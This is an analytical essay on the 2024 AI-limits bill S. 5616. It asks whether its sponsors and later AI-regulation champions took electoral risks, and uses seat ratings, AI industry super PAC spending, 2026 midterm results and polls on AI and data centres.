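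## What happened to the sponsors and to later champions of AI limits

Of the five senators who sponsored S. 5616, only Mitt Romney was retiring. Another sponsor, Angus King, ran for re-election between the release of the framework and the introduction of the bill.

### The five sponsors' seats

The table shows each sponsor's last election result before signing on. The ratings are the Cook Political Report's from shortly before the next vote for the seat. The last two columns are in full months.

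| Sponsor | Last result | Margin | Rating of next race | From April 16, 2024, to next election | From December 19, 2024, to next election |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney | 62.6% (2018) | 32 points | Solid Republican (2024) | Retiring | Retiring |
| Reed | 66.5% (2020) | 33 points | Solid Democratic (2026) | 30 months | 22 months |
| Moran | 60.0% (2022) | 23 points | None yet for 2028 | 54 months | 46 months |
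| King | 54.3% (2018) | 19 points | Solid independent (2024) | 6 months | 70 months |
| Hassan | 53.5% (2022) | 9 points | None yet for 2028 | Did not sign | 46 months |

The four senators who signed the letter in April all held seats that looked safe. Hassan's seat looked less safe. She won it in 2016 by 1,017 votes, or 0.14 percentage points. In 2022 she won by nine points, better than most polls predicted, but that does not guarantee she would win again in New Hampshire.

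King's case fits poorly with the idea that senators take risks when an election is far off. He signed the letter about six months before he faced voters, when they would have been most likely to remember an unpopular position. A safe seat could still explain why he signed. By December, the time until the next election couldn't distinguish the sponsors from other senators, because everyone staying in the Senate had at least 22 months before their next regular election.

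Romney's case is harder to interpret than it looks because his seat was also safe for Republicans. His Republican successor, John Curtis, won 62.5% of the vote, almost exactly Romney's share six years earlier. If Romney had run again, the danger would have been losing the Republican primary. He avoided that risk by retiring, but nothing suggests that Utah's Republican primary voters cared about AI in 2024.

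### How often chance would produce the same group

As of April 2024, eight sitting senators were not seeking another term. That count includes Mike Braun, who was running for governor of Indiana, and Laphonza Butler of California, who had been appointed to finish another senator's term. It excludes George Helmy of New Jersey, who appears in lists of that year's retirements but did not join the Senate until September.

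If four senators were drawn at random from the 100, the chance of getting at least one of those eight would be

1 − (92/100 × 91/99 × 90/98 × 89/97) ≈ 0.29.

The same calculation gives 35% for the five sponsors of the December bill. Leaving out Braun lowers the figure for four senators to 26%. So a group of four or five senators would fairly often include one who was retiring, even if retirement had no effect on who championed AI rules.

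Safe seats are even more common. Cook rated 23 of the 34 Senate races in 2024 as solid for one party or for the independent holding the seat. If about two-thirds of all senators have seats that safe, four senators chosen at random would all have safe seats about 20% of the time.

Five cases are too few to distinguish a real effect from chance, so these calculations don't show that the theory is wrong. The five also did not act independently. Romney probably persuaded some of the others to join, or they persuaded him.

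Romney's own timeline is also inconclusive. He announced his retirement on September 13, 2023, six days before the hearing at which he raised the idea of licensing AI models. His interest in the subject probably predated the announcement, since Senate staff usually spend weeks preparing a hearing and choosing witnesses, though the timing seems to support the theory. He may also have privately decided to leave before he announced it, and the public record doesn't show whether that decision or his interest came first.

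### What the sponsors paid

Nobody appears to have punished any of the five for the framework or the bill. The sponsors' election results and committee posts show no obvious damage, though some punishments would be hard to see, since donors who stop giving rarely explain why.

King won re-election in November 2024 with 52.1% of the vote, and his margin shrank from 19 points in 2018 to 17. Nearly every Senate race moved towards the Republicans between those two elections, so a two-point drop needs no special explanation. He also had a Democratic opponent, who took 10.8%.

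Reed was the first sponsor with a real chance of losing votes over the bill, when he ran for reelection in 2026. He won his September primary with 76.8%. His closest challenger, Connor Burbridge, an elder-care worker who had raised less than $19,000 by the end of June, received 13.4%. In November Reed beat his Republican opponent by 66.8% to 29.3%. His share rose only 0.3 points in a year when his party gained nine Senate seats, though he had little room to improve. He had raised $4.8 million by mid-October, about 23 times as much as his opponent.

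Moran and Hassan haven't faced voters since they sponsored the bill. Two weeks after introducing it, Moran became chairman of the Veterans' Affairs Committee and Hassan became the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee. Seniority largely decides such posts, so this is only weak evidence that party leaders didn't mind the bill. Moran was also already well established in his party, having run the Senate Republicans' campaign committee from 2013 to 2015.

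Moran's seat may be less safe than his 23-point win suggests. In 2026 the other Kansas senator, Roger Marshall, lost to Adam Hamilton, a Democratic pastor, by 51.2% to 45.8%. Forecasters had first expected an easy Republican win. Marshall's defeat shows that a safe seat can quickly become competitive, so a large past margin may not protect a senator who takes political risks. It isn't evidence that supporting AI rules hurts candidates, because Marshall did not sponsor the framework.

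The clearest harm was to the bill itself. Retirement may have made Romney freer to lead, but it also left him less time to do so, and none of the other four replaced him as the bill's champion. Reed has continued to work on a related subject. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 he joined four other Democrats in demanding to know why President Trump had intervened to restore Jensen Huang as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. That dispute concerned China and chip exports.

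### The champions of 2025 and 2026

By contrast, four later champions of AI limits won new six-year terms in November 2024. They were among the best-known senators in the AI debates of 2025 and 2026.

| Senator | Share of the vote, 2024 | Cook rating | Role in later AI proposals | Time to next regular election for the seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley | 55.6% | Solid Republican | Introduced S. 2938 in 2025 | About five years |
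| Bernie Sanders | 63.2% | Solid independent | Introduced a ban on superintelligence in September 2026 | About four years |
| Amy Klobuchar | 56.2% | Solid Democratic | Negotiated a bipartisan draft in September 2026 | About four years |
| Ted Cruz | 53.1% | Lean Republican | Negotiated the same draft | About four years |

Richard Blumenthal, who sponsored S. 2938 with Hawley, will not face voters until 2028. None of the five had announced a retirement.

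Sanders has proposed stricter limits than the 2024 sponsors did. The bill he introduced with Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal agency to protect the public from it, according to Crowell & Moring. He is an independent in one of the safest seats in the country, which fits the theory, but he had already taken positions well outside the mainstream of both parties for decades, including when his seats were less secure.

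Few Missouri voters are likely to leave Hawley over AI, but he supports rules that Trump opposes, which could hurt him in a Republican primary even if the general election is safe. The timing may protect him, because Trump's term ends in January 2029 and Hawley won't face primary voters until 2030.

Cruz had the least secure seat of the four in 2024 and is also the least certain champion of AI limits. He helped negotiate the draft, then blocked a separate bill for an AI Safety Board. After the election he told the Associated Press, in a report that WFTV carried, that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk". His seat was less secure and his record more cautious, but with only one senator in each position, this could easily be a coincidence. He also chaired the Commerce Committee and had to deal with a White House that opposed new rules.

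A slightly larger comparison gives more support to the idea that distance from an election matters. Thirteen senators put their names to prominent AI proposals or took part in the main talks in 2025 and 2026: these five plus Maria Cantwell, Adam Schiff, John Thune, Mark Warner, Brian Schatz, Andy Kim, John Kennedy and Chris Murphy. Only Warner's seat was up in 2026. Voters filled 35 of the 100 seats that year, so a random group of 13 senators would include, on average, four or five whose seats were up, and one or none only about 2% of the time.

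That figure is open to some doubt. The 13 are not a complete list, and some had little choice about being involved, since Thune was the majority leader and Cruz and Cantwell led their parties on the Commerce Committee. The senators also backed very different measures. But the pattern agrees with the studies of state legislators, who introduced fewer bills when they had to run again soon. Lack of time would explain the pattern as well as fear of voters would.

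There is no evidence in this group that retirement makes senators more likely to champion AI limits. None of the senators giving up seats that were on the ballot in 2026, such as Steve Daines of Montana, is among the 13. Few senators retire, so their absence proves little, but Romney has had no obvious successor among retiring senators.

Warner is an exception. He published a long AI framework in July 2026 and introduced a bill in September, rather than waiting until after his re-election race in Virginia in November. Crowell & Moring now considers him a possible chairman of the Intelligence Committee.

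House members are never far from an election, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act a little over three months before the 2026 one. Obernolte had just got through his June 2 primary with help from the AI industry. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* quotes Leading the Future, the industry's main campaign group, praising him among "proven legislative champions" who had shown leadership on AI. The group wanted one national set of AI rules, and his draft would have overridden many state laws. A bill that limits AI companies in some ways can therefore win its sponsor their support, so sponsoring one is not always a political risk.

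### The industry's campaign money

The 2024 sponsors had an advantage over later champions of AI limits because nobody had yet set up a large fund to defeat politicians over AI. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025, 16 months after the framework and eight months after the bill. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

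*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes a political spending model that the cryptocurrency industry had tried in 2024. A company or group of investors collects a very large fund, supports friendly candidates in both parties and makes an example of a few hostile ones. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future raised more than $125 million in 2025. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

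A rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules and also has industry money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. However, Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit it donated to from spending the money on elections, so the two sides' campaign funds were probably less equal than their fundraising totals.

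Using Federal Election Commission filings, Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores of New York. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), which also uses federal filings, counts $777.4 million of outside spending in all House and Senate primaries. Based on these figures, the two AI networks accounted for about 6.5% of the total.

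The AI networks did much less in the general election. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's findings. Only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular their industry was. The groups may also have preferred to help candidates who were going to win anyway, since new members of Congress tend to remember early supporters.

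The filings give an incomplete picture. Bot Mutiny adds that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog group alleges this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

The network's riskier bets mostly failed. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that Senator Darline Graham, a South Carolina Republican, lost with 46.5% of the vote after its Republican arm spent over $2 million on her. Two Republican House candidates, Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, lost after receiving more than $500,000 each. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory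 efforts".

Public First had an interest in describing them that way. Republican campaign spending of every kind did badly in 2026. SLF PAC, the main fund for Republican Senate candidates, spent $345.1 million in races that had been called by mid-November, and PaidForPolitics found that only 3% of it backed winners. So Leading the Future's losses are weak evidence that voters rejected its candidates because of AI. Dozens of its other candidates won, many in safe seats.

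By 2026, politicians could face expensive attacks for being too close to AI companies as well as for opposing them. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of the industry, spent more than $1 million against Flint and a similar sum against Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic representative from California, and both lost.

Spending figures also don't reflect whatever the threat of spending achieved. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for tighter regulation, argues that Leading the Future wanted to frighten lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out" on AI safety. Any lawmakers it frightened would have proposed nothing, so the network would have had no reason to spend against them. The threat could be large, since a single industry committee, Think Big, spent over $8 million against Bores, more than Reed raised for his entire 2026 campaign.

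### Candidates who ran on AI limits

Bores's case is the best evidence that supporting AI rules can hurt a politician. As a member of the New York State Assembly, he wrote a bill to regulate AI, and Leading the Future promised to spend millions to keep him out of Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district to Micah Lasher in June 2026. Scripps News reports that he blamed AI "oligarchs". However, he also told Sledge that the spending had drawn attention to the issue.

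It's not clear that the attacks decided the race. The $21.3 million includes money spent to help him, and primaries also depend on endorsements, local loyalties and how well voters know the candidates. His opponent was a fellow Democrat in a strongly Democratic city, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen to a senator backed by a national party.

Others with strong positions on AI won in November:

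- Scott Wiener, the author of several California AI laws, won a House seat there. He wants safety standards that independent bodies verify, with fines for companies that break them.
- Abdul El-Sayed won a Senate seat in Michigan. His plan would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, and create an independent AI safety agency.
- William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after a campaign centred on opposition to local data centres. He also called for a pause in AI development.

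El-Sayed's and Lawrence's cases are more informative than Wiener's because they ran in Michigan, where the previous Senate race, in 2024, was a toss-up that the Democrat won with 48.6%. Both men supported stricter measures than anything in the 2024 bill, and evidently they did not need safe seats to do so. But Democrats won almost every competitive race in 2026, and either man might have won by more if he had never mentioned AI.

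There is also a selection problem, because these names come from Crowell & Moring's survey of the new Congress, which probably leaves out candidates who lost. Someone who campaigned on AI safety and lost an obscure primary would be hard to find, and Bores is well known mainly because of the money involved. A fair test would compare everyone who ran on AI limits, listed before the votes, with similar candidates who did not.

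### What the exit polls measured

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor (23%) or a major one (33%), according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Most of the other evidence concerns data centres rather than AI itself.

In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Voters approved 40 of the 41 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. That article, by survey researchers, also explains the reasons for the opposition. In August, the researchers asked 1,000 adults about data centres and let them give reasons in their own words.

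| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Harm to the environment | 28% |
| Harm to local quality of life | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and its industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the third reason is close to the 2024 sponsors' concerns, and it is much broader. Someone who distrusts AI companies may be thinking about jobs or children's safety. The researchers report no separate category for weapons or loss of control, so their survey can't show how many people worried about either.

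CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that people who thought AI would do more harm than good tended to oppose data centres. Most voters held that view of AI. The same poll found that data centres were not voters' most important issue, and Nazzaro and Frazin list the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ahead of them.

The polls can't show how many votes the issue changed either. In the August survey, people who opposed data centres preferred the local Democratic candidate for the House by 48% to 25%, and the researchers still found a link after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But some of those voters might have turned against data centres because Democratic candidates did, rather than choosing the candidates because of the issue. A poll that followed the same people through the year could help separate the two effects.

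Several politicians plainly thought the issue mattered. Senate Republicans' campaign committee warned that data centres were an "anchor" around Jon Husted's neck, and he then lost his Ohio seat to Sherrod Brown. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott and Attorney General Ken Paxton abruptly changed their positions on data centres but still lost. Both faced a national swing against Republicans, and Abbott's opponent said he had paused permits in name only.

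An October survey comes closer to measuring support for something like S. 5616: 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI, according to the National Law Review. A senator could reasonably read that as permission to propose a law, but it does not show whether voters wanted a 90-day review of frontier models or would notice if she dropped one in negotiations.

If these findings are even roughly right, voters rewarded most politicians who championed AI rules in 2026, which is evidence against the theory that doing so took courage. Leading the Future spent money opposing such politicians, mostly in primaries. Both the voter support and the opposition spending were much weaker in April 2024, so the sponsors' decision didn't carry much political risk or reward. The 2026 results therefore can't show how much the framework hurt them politically.

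### Other explanations for who took part

The sponsors' work on national security explains the group better than their electoral positions do. All five had committee posts dealing with defence, intelligence or emerging threats, and people who spend their time on terrorism and hostile states would naturally begin with weapons. Holding a safe seat would not explain why they chose nuclear threats over deepfakes.

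If 40 of the 100 senators held a comparable security post, four chosen at random would all hold one only about 2% of the time, compared with 20% for all four having safe seats. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for the security explanation, because it's easy to define "comparable" to fit the four senators already in mind. Many senators with the same posts did nothing about frontier AI, so expertise can't be the whole reason.

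Committee posts also help explain the later champions, since senators tend to regulate through the committees where they have influence. Hawley and Blumenthal, on a Judiciary subcommittee, wanted victims to be able to sue, while Cruz and Cantwell, on the Commerce Committee, worked on proposals that relied on the Commerce Department or its standards body. On this reading, Romney's retirement mattered less than which subcommittee he happened to be leading when chatbots became famous.

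Conviction is the hardest explanation to test. All five sponsors cited national security in the statements that Senator Hassan's office published with the bill, but politicians word such statements carefully. Romney's remarks at the 2023 hearing are better evidence. He said he was more terrified of AI than hopeful about it, which was more than a senator needed to say to sound responsible. He might have felt free to say it because he was leaving the Senate. But he might have said it anyway, since he had voted to convict a president of his own party in 2020, when he had nearly five years left in his term and had not ruled out another.

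Outside events probably did most to determine when the senators acted. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022, Biden's executive order of October 2023 had provided a threshold they could use, and Schumer's working group was about to publish its plan. Any senator who wanted extreme risks in that plan had to write in the spring of 2024. That included King, who signed while up for re-election that autumn.
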